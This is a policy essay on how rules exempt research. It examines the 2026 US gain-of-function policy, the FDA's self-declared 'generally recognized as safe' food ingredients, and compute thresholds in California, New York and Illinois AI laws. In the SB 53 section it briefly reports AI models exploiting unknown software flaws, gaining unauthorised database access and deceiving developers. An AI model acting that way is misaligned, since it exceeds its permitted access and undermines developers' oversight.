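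The scientists are looking for weaknesses, so they don't "seek" resistance. But if switching off one gene helps the bacterium survive, they will have achieved it anyway. An expert who expected this to happen at least once among hundreds of genes might call the risk substantial. Another expert might answer that slightly better survival in a dish isn't resistance in any sense that matters to a doctor. The policy doesn't specify how much resistance counts.

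The second condition is harder to apply. A lenient reviewer could say that one more resistant strain in a secure laboratory is very unlikely to overwhelm a health system, because drug-resistant tuberculosis already exists in patients, the disease usually spreads slowly and doctors have other drugs. A strict reviewer could reply that the policy requires only that serious consequences "could" result, which might happen if a worker caught the strain and passed it on before anyone noticed.

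The lenient reviewer would let the laboratory start work, while the strict one would prohibit federal funding. A reviewer between them would put the study in the "potential" category, and the laboratory would have to change the study so that it could not produce prohibited results, perhaps by using a weakened strain. That change might be a good solution, or it might make the results useless for treating patients.

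A footnote in the policy adds that when research contributes to medical countermeasures, its benefits "should be weighed" against the possible harm. This could allow the study to proceed, but the policy doesn't explain how a benefit would change the study's category, and the main text prohibits dangerous gain-of-function research without exception.

Under any reasonable reading, the policy would allow the laboratory to compare the DNA of resistant tuberculosis bacteria from patients with that of ordinary ones, because the comparison alone would give no microbe any new ability.

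### Who signs, and who checks

The policy first requires the lead researcher on any life sciences project to attest in writing, before applying for federal money, whether it is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The university must also attest that the researcher classified the project correctly, and a designated official must certify that the application is truthful. Even an ecologist who counts birds has to sign, though for her the burden should be a form and some annual training.

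If a researcher thinks a project might qualify, she and a university committee must analyse its risks and benefits before applying. If an agency then wants to fund it, the researcher and committee must write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. These go to the independent review body, whose members will include specialists in microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and national security. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the documents, "to the extent practicable," but the funding agency makes the decision.

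Funding agencies must look for risky projects that researchers failed to declare. The review body may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. There is no minimum, so the body could audit very few and still comply. How many false attestations a given audit rate would catch can be calculated, and it matters for any exemption based on self-classification.

A researcher or institution that breaks the rules may lose its current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. These penalties can be imposed not only for deliberate lies but also for failure "to recognize and report" dangerous research that arises unexpectedly. A researcher who discovers mid-project that her work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. The government may treat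 one person's violation as the whole institution's. Every award must also state that compliance is material to payment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. This gives universities another reason to involve their lawyers.

A university might reason like the cautious official in the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that declaring a harmless project costs it $1 million in delay and staff time, and that a five-year ban would cost it $500 million. If one in ten undeclared projects that should have gone to review led to a ban, the expected penalty for each would be $50 million. The university would then do best to declare any project with more than a 2% chance of meeting the definition. The government might rarely impose a full ban, but university lawyers have to plan before anyone knows how often it will.

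Researchers, by contrast, have reasons not to declare a project, since doing so means months of extra work and the possibility of losing it. Requiring both signatures could balance the two biases. It could also discourage researchers from proposing projects that the two signers would argue about. Those projects would never reach the review body, so they wouldn't appear in its annual public report.

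That report is still an improvement on the 2017 framework. If it shows how many declared projects the body cleared, outsiders can see whether universities are sending the body too much harmless work. But the policy provides no appeal for a researcher who thinks the body has misclassified her project, or for a member of the public who thinks it has cleared something dangerous.

### No fast route for harmless projects

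The 2026 policy reserves expedited review for urgent research, whereas in research on human subjects it is for studies that pose minimal risk. The head of an agency may request it only if the expected benefits exceed the risks and the research either responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is "critical to national security." The review body must then finish within 30 days. A tuberculosis study that a university declared unnecessarily, out of caution, doesn't qualify, even if reviewers could easily clear it.

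Urgent research needs a fast route, because a three-month wait during an epidemic could lead to deaths. The simplest cases need one too. As written, the policy offers a fast route to projects backed by a senior official, and a small laboratory is unlikely to have that backing.

Parts of the policy also contradict each other in ways that could burden low-risk institutions. One section requires a review committee with at least five expert members only at institutions whose research might involve dangerous gain-of-function work. Another requires the committee at every institution that receives "any federal life sciences funding." Under the second, a small college whose only grant is for studying birds would need the committee even though it does no dangerous gain-of-function work. The policy also requires researchers to write a risk plan before they can get funding for "potential" research,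 but under the policy's definitions, this is not a plan for allowing such research. Agencies can fix both problems in their guidance. Until they do, a university that follows the text literally will do more than it probably needs to.

Universities may have to adapt to two new systems at once, because NIH also plans to replace its older biosafety guidelines and reduce administrative requirements for low-risk work. OSTP must review the gain-of-function policy at least every four years, so a bad definition could go as long as four years before it is reviewed.

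### Computational and private research

The policy's clearest exemption is for purely computational research. Scientists may build biological models and software, and use them to design new biological agents, without breaching the prohibition, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once they propose to create or modify a dangerous agent in the laboratory. OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

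Researchers can apply this simple boundary themselves, and it spares a great deal of harmless work. A computer model can't infect anyone, but the information in a design can still be dangerous, and the policy includes an "information hazard" among the serious consequences that research might have. If a federally funded scientist published the design for a more transmissible virus, somebody without federal funding could try to make it. The exemption is therefore about right if making the agent is harder than designing it, and too loose otherwise.

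Private research is a larger gap. Universities that receive federal life sciences money must report relevant projects even when someone else funds them. Institutions with no such money are only encouraged to follow equivalent procedures, though they may lose eligibility for future federal funding if they don't. That risk gives a company that never wants a federal grant little reason to comply. The U.S. government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take new legislation.

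### Supporters and critics

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya announced the policy on 28 July in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), calling it the first explicit government-wide prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Nextgov, he argued that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedicine must watch for risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders must answer for how they evaluate those risks. HHS promised to keep supporting research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics.

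HHS also claims in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the new policy replaces several subjective ones with "a single, clear standard." The policy does set a single standard, but the tuberculosis example shows that it isn't yet clear.

ASM told CIDRAP News that the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that shutting them down would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the attempt to bring other countries up to American standards but would rather spend money on safe facilities and training than prohibit useful research. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that she thought the government intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease.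 The policy's wording can't prove or disprove that intention, but the policy could have a chilling effect without it, because researchers who watched NIH suspend tuberculosis studies in 2025 have reason to be cautious.

Lipsitch's criticism is harder for supporters to dismiss because he wants strict controls. He cautiously supported the executive order in May 2025, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked. Other experts were already calling its wording vague and too broad. After reading the 2026 policy, Lipsitch told Reardon that the ways officials might implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive." One agency could approve a dangerous experiment and another could refuse a harmless one under the same vague sentence. Researchers can't tell which to expect until they see the guidance and the first decisions.

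### Still waiting for guidance

The new policy did not end the suspensions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued on 28 July, said that flagged projects would stay paused until agencies had published their guidance and the review body existed. NIH could then start processing them under the new rules. The *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of biology societies, told researchers the same thing in August, and in early September NIH's policy page still listed the projects as paused.

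The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to universities. Another passage gives departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027, for their own guidance. ASPR has announced that a federally funded research centre will run the review body, to protect its independence, and has promised more details. By early December there were no news reports that NIH had issued its guidance or that any suspended project had resumed, although NIH could have restarted individual awards without publicity.

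If the guidance and the review body are ready by 16 January 2027 and the body takes its full 90 days, a laboratory that lost its funding in June 2025 will have waited 22 months, until April 2027, for a recommendation on whether its research was dangerous.

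## Food ingredients exempted as generally recognized as safe

The complaints about human subjects review and the tuberculosis suspensions were mostly that officials held up harmless research. American food law has the opposite problem. In 1958 Congress required companies to get FDA approval before putting a new additive in food, but exempted ingredients that experts already considered safe. Companies may decide for themselves whether an ingredient qualifies, and they don't have to tell anyone. Most new ingredients now reach the market through the exemption, and the FDA doesn't know what all of them are.

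### The 1958 law

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 put the burden of proof on companies. A company that wants to use a new additive must petition the FDA with evidence that it is safe, then wait for a regulation that permits it.

Without an exemption, a soup company might have had to petition for permission to use salt. Congress therefore defined "food additive" to exclude any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for its intended use. FDA regulations list salt, pepper, vinegar and baking powder as examples.

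Experts can use past experience to judge an ingredient safe if it was common in food before 1958, but they need scientific evidence for anything newer. This distinction is reasonable, but it allows an exemption intended for ingredients like salt to also cover newly invented substances.

On paper, the exemption removes only the government's check before an ingredient goes on sale. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the agency's economic analysis of a rule it proposed in August 2026, explains that a GRAS ingredient must be as safe as an approved additive. The company needs the same quantity and quality of evidence as it would for an additive, and the evidence that establishes safety must be public.

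### From petitions to voluntary notices

Manufacturers have been free to reach their own GRAS conclusions since 1958, according to HHS. For many years, a company that wanted reassurance could petition the FDA to confirm its conclusion. The FDA then had to complete a slow formal rulemaking, during which the company could sell the ingredient.

In 1997 the FDA proposed a simpler system. A company would send a notice with its evidence and its conclusion that an ingredient was generally recognized as safe, and the FDA would reply with a letter. The agency hoped that a faster process would persuade more companies to notify it. It filed the first notice in 1998, under what was officially a pilot programme, and didn't issue a final rule until August 2016, 18 years later. By then the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, had sued over the delay.

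The notices remained voluntary, so a company that expects difficult questions from the FDA can avoid them by not submitting a notice. If it submits one and the FDA raises questions, the company can ask the agency to stop its evaluation and may still sell the ingredient based on its own conclusion that the ingredient is generally recognized as safe.

| Outcome of GRAS notices, 1998 to March 2025 | Number | Share |
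|---|---|---|
| FDA had no questions | 961 | 73% |
| FDA stopped evaluating at the company's request | 231 | 18% |
| Still pending | 94 | 7% |
| FDA found an insufficient basis for the conclusion | 23 | 2% |

Most new ingredients no longer go through the approval process that Congress created. In 2022 the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns for stricter chemical rules, counted 766 new food chemicals since 2000 and found that only ten had gone through that process. Companies had filed voluntary notices for many of the others. But the count couldn't include ingredients that companies had not disclosed, so the share with formal approval was probably even smaller.

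### Who decides that an ingredient is safe

GAO's *Food Safety* (2010), a report by Congress's auditors based on FDA data and interviews with people in and around the industry, concluded that the FDA's "oversight process does not help ensure the safety of all new GRAS determinations". The agency reviewed only the determinations that companies chose to submit, and it didn't monitor whether companies had made the others properly.

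The auditors also found that the FDA had not systematically re-examined older GRAS ingredients since the 1980s. Campaigners and members of the public had filed 11 petitions about such ingredients, including salt, between 2004 and 2008, and the FDA had largely not responded. *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) concluded that the agency had dealt with only a few of the auditors' criticisms.

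*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined who made the safety decisions behind 451 voluntary notices sent between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22.4% of the decisions, and an employee of a consulting firm hired by the manufacturer made another 13.3%. Expert panels chosen by the manufacturer or its consultant made the remaining 64.3%. One person served on 128 of the 290 panels.

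These ties don't show that any particular decision was wrong. NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* quotes a defender of the panels who said the critics should be pleased to see such an experienced toxicologist on so many of them. Few people do have the necessary expertise, but an expert who depends on manufacturers for repeat work has a reason to agree with them. The study also covered only decisions that companies were willing to show the FDA, and nobody has comparable figures for the rest.

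The FDA now recommends that companies vet panel members for bias. The companies keep the records of this vetting and don't send them to the agency, according to FDA (2025).

### An unknown error rate

The FDA doesn't know how many ingredients companies have declared GRAS without telling it. A 2011 study, based partly on interviews with people in the food industry, put the number at about 1,000. The FDA treats this as a minimum and assumes the true figure is between 1,000 and 3,000. The upper limit is a guess that allows for growth since 2011. At the midpoint of 2,000, companies have never notified the FDA about roughly 60% of the ingredients in its calculation.

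The calculation leaves out flavourings, which mostly go to a panel convened by the industry's trade association. That panel has evaluated 3,016 substances, of which FDA regulations authorise 1,256 as flavours and prohibit 20. The other 1,740 are on the market under the GRAS exemption.

To estimate how often the unreported conclusions would fail a review, the FDA has to use the failure rate among the notices it received. Of the 984 notices it ruled on, 23 failed, or 2.3%. If every company that withdrew a notice also lacked adequate evidence, the rate rises to 254 out of 1,215, or 20.9%. Applied to 1,000 to 3,000 unreported ingredients, these rates imply that between 23 and 627 lack an adequate basis for the exemption.

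Even this range is based on the assumption that unreported ingredients resemble reported ones. The failure rate would be higher if companies send the FDA their strongest cases and withhold the weak ones, and lower if they don't bother to report ingredients that are obviously safe. The FDA says it is uncertain whether companies that did not submit notices are more or less likely to need further data. A failed notice also means only that the evidence was insufficient. Some companies later submitted a successful notice, on average about two years after the original.

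### Tara flour

In the spring of 2022, the American meal company Daily Harvest sold a lentil and leek dish that contained tara flour, a high-protein powder made from the seeds of a South American tree. About 400 people reported falling ill, some with liver problems, and more than 100 went to hospital. The company recalled the dish and identified tara flour as the likely cause.

Nobody had sent the FDA a notice about tara flour. The agency examined its legal status only after the outbreak, and in May 2024 it concluded that the flour did not qualify as GRAS and was an unapproved additive. The case shows that the FDA can first learn about an ingredient from a recall, but it doesn't prove that the exemption hurt anyone, because the agency said it had found no evidence that the flour caused the illnesses. A review before sale might also have missed the problem, but reviewers could have asked for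 toxicity tests.

### The case for the exemption

The best argument for the exemption is that it lets the FDA spend its time on more important work than approving ingredients like vinegar. *The Future of GRAS*, an article in IFT's magazine for food technologists, reports that even the 2010 audit described the GRAS concept as useful. The record of voluntary notices also supports the exemption, since the FDA had no questions about 961 of the 984 on which it reached a verdict.

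Limited staff is a real constraint, mainly because of the backlog of ingredients already on the market. The FDA expects about 99 more notices a year if they become compulsory, and it allows two reviewers 63 hours each per notice, which adds up to about six full-time jobs. For ingredients already on the market, it expects about 6,740 short filings and allows two reviewers 11 hours each per filing. Just checking these filings and posting them on a public list would take one person about 70 years.

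Companies are also liable for what they sell, which gives them a reason to be careful even without the FDA. Liability works reasonably well when an ingredient makes people ill within days and they know what they ate, but it works badly for slow harms. Partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, raise the risk of heart disease, but a person who has a heart attack at 60 can't show which company's biscuits contributed to it. Companies used these oils as GRAS ingredients for decades before the FDA withdrew that status in 2015 because of the risk.

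### The 2026 proposal

On 10 March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore ending self-determination, as the law firm Gibson Dunn recounts in *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). The rule the FDA proposed in August 2026 is more modest. Companies would have to notify the FDA of new GRAS conclusions but would still reach those conclusions themselves. At an October webinar, FDA officials stressed that qualifying ingredients would remain exempt from approval (Sherman, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*, 2026). Companies could even start selling an ingredient before sending the notice, as the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory points out in *Self-GRAS No More?*.

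Companies would have one year to send a short filing, without safety data, for ingredients already on the market. The FDA would post the filings publicly without necessarily reviewing them. It would consider a company's failure to file when choosing which ingredients to review.

Consumer groups think the proposal is too weak. The Center for Science in the Public Interest complained that it "lacks clear enforcement mechanisms" and that the FDA would still lack full information on the safety of chemicals already in food (CSPI, 2026). In *A Regulatory Mirage* (Ronholm and Hansen, 2026), two Consumer Reports specialists call the short filings a loophole and warn that the work would probably exceed the FDA's capacity without more staff. Heidi Overton, the nominee to lead the FDA, has also said that the agency needs more support to make notices compulsory (Zimmerman, 2026). A trade association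 is also concerned about capacity, but because slow reviews could keep products off the shelves (Nutritional Outlook, 2026).

The FDA may not have the power to require notices. When it issued the 2016 rule, it conceded that the law gave it no express authority to require them, and AGG expects a serious legal challenge to any such requirement. Campaigners sued to overturn the 2016 rule, arguing that it unlawfully handed the government's job to companies, but a federal judge in New York ruled for the FDA in 2021. At that time courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. The FDA would now have to persuade a court that the 1958 law allows compulsory notices, even though it treated them as voluntary for decades.

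Change will be slow even if the FDA succeeds. The agency extended the original 9 December deadline for comments because food manufacturers wanted more time (Beach, *FDA extends comment period for GRAS proposed rule*, 2026). Before the proposal appeared, Petfood Industry said a final rule was unlikely before late 2028 (*FDA GRAS rule timeline pushed to December 2026*, 2026). Companies would then have about 20 months to comply (Keller & Heckman, *FDA Announces Proposed Mandatory GRAS Notification Rule*, 2026). They might therefore not have to file notices until about 2030, more than 70 years after Congress created the exemption.

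### From food to research

A wrong exemption is much less risky for food companies than for the universities that insist on checking exempt studies of people. The FDA may never contact a company that wrongly declares an ingredient GRAS, and the company can start selling much sooner than a competitor that waits for approval.

An AI regulator that let laboratories exempt themselves without notifying it would have the same problem as the FDA. If it heard of no accidents in exempt projects for five years, it couldn't tell whether the laboratories had classified their work well or had kept accidents quiet, so it would have no sound basis for tightening or widening the exemption. To find out, it would need at least a list of the exempt projects and a way to check a sample of them.

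The comparison with academic research is weak in some respects. A food company earns money each time somebody eats its ingredient, while a doctoral student gains much less from misclassifying an experiment. Most experiments never leave the laboratory, whereas millions of people may eat a new ingredient. Academics usually want to publish, so their colleagues have a chance to notice a dangerous project, even if only after the work is done.

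Notifying would also be a greater burden for academic researchers than for food companies. The FDA estimates that a full GRAS notice takes 180 hours to prepare. A food company can spare that time, but a doctoral student would need more than a month, so a notice for exempt research would have to be far shorter. An AI company that trains a model it intends to sell and calls the training research is much more like a food company.

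## US state AI laws that exempt research by size or institution

AI laws in California, New York and Illinois depend mostly on numerical thresholds. They regulate a developer only if it trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and they reserve the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most academic researchers can quickly tell that they are far below the computing threshold, so they don't have to trust an official's judgement, though they do have to trust whoever can change the threshold.

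### Why academics opposed SB 1047

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, according to a survey of state bills by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Lawfare reports that the bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms.

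Hardly any university could have spent $100 million on one model, but some academics still opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that it would damage academic research, which relies on models that anyone can download. Companies might stop releasing these models if they had to be able to shut them down and could be held liable for what other people did with them. The final text partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but it kept the liability. Other prominent academics, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, supported the bill.

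Li's worry applies to research exemptions generally. Her students already had no direct duties under SB 1047's thresholds, so an explicit exemption for universities would have added nothing. The rules could still have hurt them by affecting the companies that supplied their models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He then set up a working group co-led by Li. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach called "trust but verify", and in September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. SB 53 has no shutdown duty, compulsory audits or special liability for catastrophes, so companies have much less reason to stop releasing models to academics. But it has the same compute threshold as SB 1047, so it also misses small models that might be dangerous.

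### Three laws with almost the same coverage

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. Illinois's governor signed a third law on 6 July 2026, the first in any state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, because the largest developers operate in all three states.

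AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have nearly identical wording in many places. The Illinois text is the engrossed bill, the version printed before final passage.

| | California | New York | Illinois (engrossed bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
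| Training compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Annual revenue for heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| University exemption | None | Academic research at accredited New York institutions | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
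| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |

A developer above both thresholds must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

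A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has much less to do. It must report serious incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risks, and publish basic facts about each model it releases, such as its intended uses. The fines in the table apply only to the larger developers.

Under the Illinois bill, the company chooses and pays its auditor, much as food companies choose and pay GRAS panels. The bill forbids other financial ties between them and any payment that depends on the result, but that may not be enough. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, points out that before the financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to risky securities while taking money from the banks that sold them.

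### How far universities are from the threshold

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token, with about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameters should change.

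A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, therefore needs about

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 operations

This is about 600 times below the threshold of 10^26 operations, which a developer could reach by training a trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens.

The cost gap is just as large. If a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the smaller model would take about 117,000 chip-hours and cost around $230,000, which a well-funded laboratory might be able to afford. The larger one would cost about $140 million.

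The revenue threshold helps start-ups, but only the compute threshold protects big universities. Stanford's revenue is far above $500 million a year, so if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, California's law as written would apparently make it a "large frontier developer" with the same duties as a leading AI company.

Many academics modify existing models instead of training their own. All three texts count the original training when they measure a modified model's compute, so a student's altered copy of a very large model could be a frontier model. But California and New York regulate only a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, which the student has not done. The Illinois bill refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This probably excludes the student too, but a university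 might want its lawyers to confirm that.

The laws also allow outside researchers to study models before release. Sharing a model doesn't count as deploying it if the main purpose is to let others develop or evaluate it, and the Illinois bill adds "researching" to these purposes. A company can therefore give academics early access without first publishing the report that a release requires.

### New York's university exemption

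In 2026, after Salib had defended the RAISE Act, New York replaced the act's original test for large developers, which was based on their spending on computing, with California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended act still exempts universities, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The exemption covers accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also covers Empire AI, a consortium that provides shared computing power for research, whether or not it is doing such research. The exemption makes almost no difference now because university models are far below the threshold. It could matter if universities pooled enough computing power to build a frontier model, or if legislators lowered the threshold.

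In that case, the Act would exempt a group at Cornell, but not one at Princeton whose model operated in New York, nor an independent non-profit laboratory. The Act doesn't define academic research, so somebody would have to decide whether a company-funded project run by a professor was academic.

The exemption is also broader than it needs to be. Under the RAISE Act, "nothing in this article" applies to an exempt university, not even the duty to report accidents. If thieves stole a dangerous model from the university and people died as a result, it wouldn't have to tell the state. Legislators could have excused universities from writing safety frameworks but still required them to report serious incidents, which would take no work unless one occurred.

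Public universities may fall outside the New York and Illinois laws. Both laws regulate a "person", and their definitions of that term end with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that the drafters didn't have state institutions in mind. A private university such as Northwestern would be covered if it crossed the compute threshold.

### Two ways for a threshold to age

A fixed compute threshold can become outdated as more ordinary projects exceed it because computing gets cheaper, and as better training methods let developers build dangerous models below it.

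Cheaper computing would take a long time to bring most universities under the law. If the price halved every two years, the $140 million model would still cost about $1 million after 14 years. Companies will cross the threshold much sooner. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that, by outside estimates, only a few models had exceeded 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that more could do so over time, bringing more developers under the law.

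Better methods could take capable models outside these laws faster. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 in five years and cost about $4 million at the same chip prices. Many companies and some universities could afford that, and none of the three laws would apply to them. Both rates are illustrative, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact figures.

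Developers can also copy some of a large model's abilities with much less computing by training a small model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the final version doesn't, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The change exempts many harmless models, since distillation is a common way to make AI cheap enough to use, but it also exempts any dangerous ones.

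California's legislators knew about this weakness, and SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose serious catastrophic risks and require another law. But moving a single threshold can't keep the law up to date, because legislators would have to raise it to exclude projects that have become ordinary and lower it to include efficient models that have become dangerous.

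### Who can move the threshold

In all three states, only the legislature can change who is covered. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consult academics, among others, and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this. New York's new AI office can also recommend changes in reports due from 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency can do so in reports due from 2029.

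An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed this power and a plan for independent audits "to address opposition concerns", according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold benefits mid-sized companies, which fits the lobbying tactics that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described, although legislators may simply have found the arguments for it convincing.

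Removing the attorney general's power to change the threshold protects researchers from an official who might suddenly lower it after a scare, but it also prevents a quick correction when the threshold is plainly wrong. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026) counts this rigidity as a limitation of the American laws and notes that the EU's AI Act is more flexible. The recombinant DNA rules went unchanged for two and a half years because NIH had no procedure for revising them. California has a procedure for producing advice, but the legislature doesn't have to act on it.

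Officials keep some discretion over what covered developers must do. New York's AI office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider additional reporting requirements, so a developer that knows it is covered still can't be sure what its duties will be in two years.

Developers also measure their own compute, so in effect they classify themselves. A developer that concludes it is just below the threshold doesn't have to file anything. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have registered, so outsiders can at least notice a missing name. But what counts toward the threshold is open to argument. For example, the laws include the original training run and later modifications but don't mention compute used to generate synthetic training data.

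A company using 9 × 10^25 operations has an incentive to settle each of these doubts in its own favour, but they don't matter for a doctoral student using 10^23. A clear numerical threshold therefore removes most of the need for trust when people are far below it, as nearly all academics are, but much less when companies are close to it.

### California's first year

SB 53's first year has brought more complaints about what large companies don't have to disclose than about burdens on research. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on implementing the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 a critical first step, but say California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also list which companies to cover among the choices the state still faces.

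The text of SB 53 makes their concern about incidents easy to understand. They report that AI models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. But the law generally requires a report only if somebody is hurt, a catastrophe occurs, or a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A company whose model broke into a database without any of these happening might not have to tell the state.

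Supporters of light regulation are fairly satisfied. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right first step in regulating a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 is better than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047, but that its value will depend on how the state implements it.

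SB 53 barely touches universities, so none of this is strong evidence about how California would treat university research under a broader law. The state's first annual report on incidents and its first recommendations on coverage are both due by 1 January 2027. Few people understand these questions, and the regulator, its critics and the companies are closely connected. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had moved to the California office that receives incident reports, another had moved to Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers had moved to OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone's judgement was biased.

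Pressure to expand the law is already growing. Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that Newsom asked state agencies in September 2026 for recommendations on mandatory outside verification, wider incident reporting and "kill switches". Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that included audit and shutdown requirements. Loesel's fear that light rules will become strict ones therefore has some support in California, although AI models' capabilities also changed a great deal in those two years.

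In December, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would restrict how much computing power the biggest developers can devote to AI research and development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to a developer that had spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. This compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, but the spending test would still exclude every university. Combining the two tests lets legislators cover more efficient models without covering academics, although a dangerous model from a low-budget project would still be exempt.

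The writer Zvi Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 in *RTFB* (2026), a review of the new California bills. He says he would not have endorsed a bill like it a year earlier, because he would have worried that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now considers the risk from AI urgent enough to accept that possibility, though he doesn't necessarily trust regulators more than he did.

### Exempting research by capability

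States could instead regulate models according to what they can do. A capability test could cover a small model that helps people make biological weapons and exempt a huge one that only forecasts the weather. But somebody has to judge the capabilities, and a researcher may not know what her model can do until she has trained it.

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have required permits for the most powerful systems, with a "fast-track" form to exempt tools that had little to do with major security risks, such as self-driving cars, fraud detection and recommendation engines. The form would have helped a company with a powerful but specialised product more than an academic running harmless experiments on general-purpose models, because those were the kind of model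 the bill was meant to control. An official would also have had to accept the form, so applicants would have depended on the agency's staff and its attitude to risk.

SB 53 uses capability in a more limited way. Companies above certain compute and revenue limits must write a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities. Small projects are exempt from this requirement. Each company sets its own capability thresholds, which is a weakness because the public has to trust it to choose sensible ones.

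The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act depends much more heavily on capability. It forbids six "precursor" traits and lists no exemption for research. Its sponsors say existing models already have one of these traits, the capacity to automate AI research.

People who think today's best models are already too dangerous will want a ban that covers them, and a ban that exempted every existing system might come too late. But self-improvement is hard to define. Lorica asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. University groups now use agents for similar tasks.

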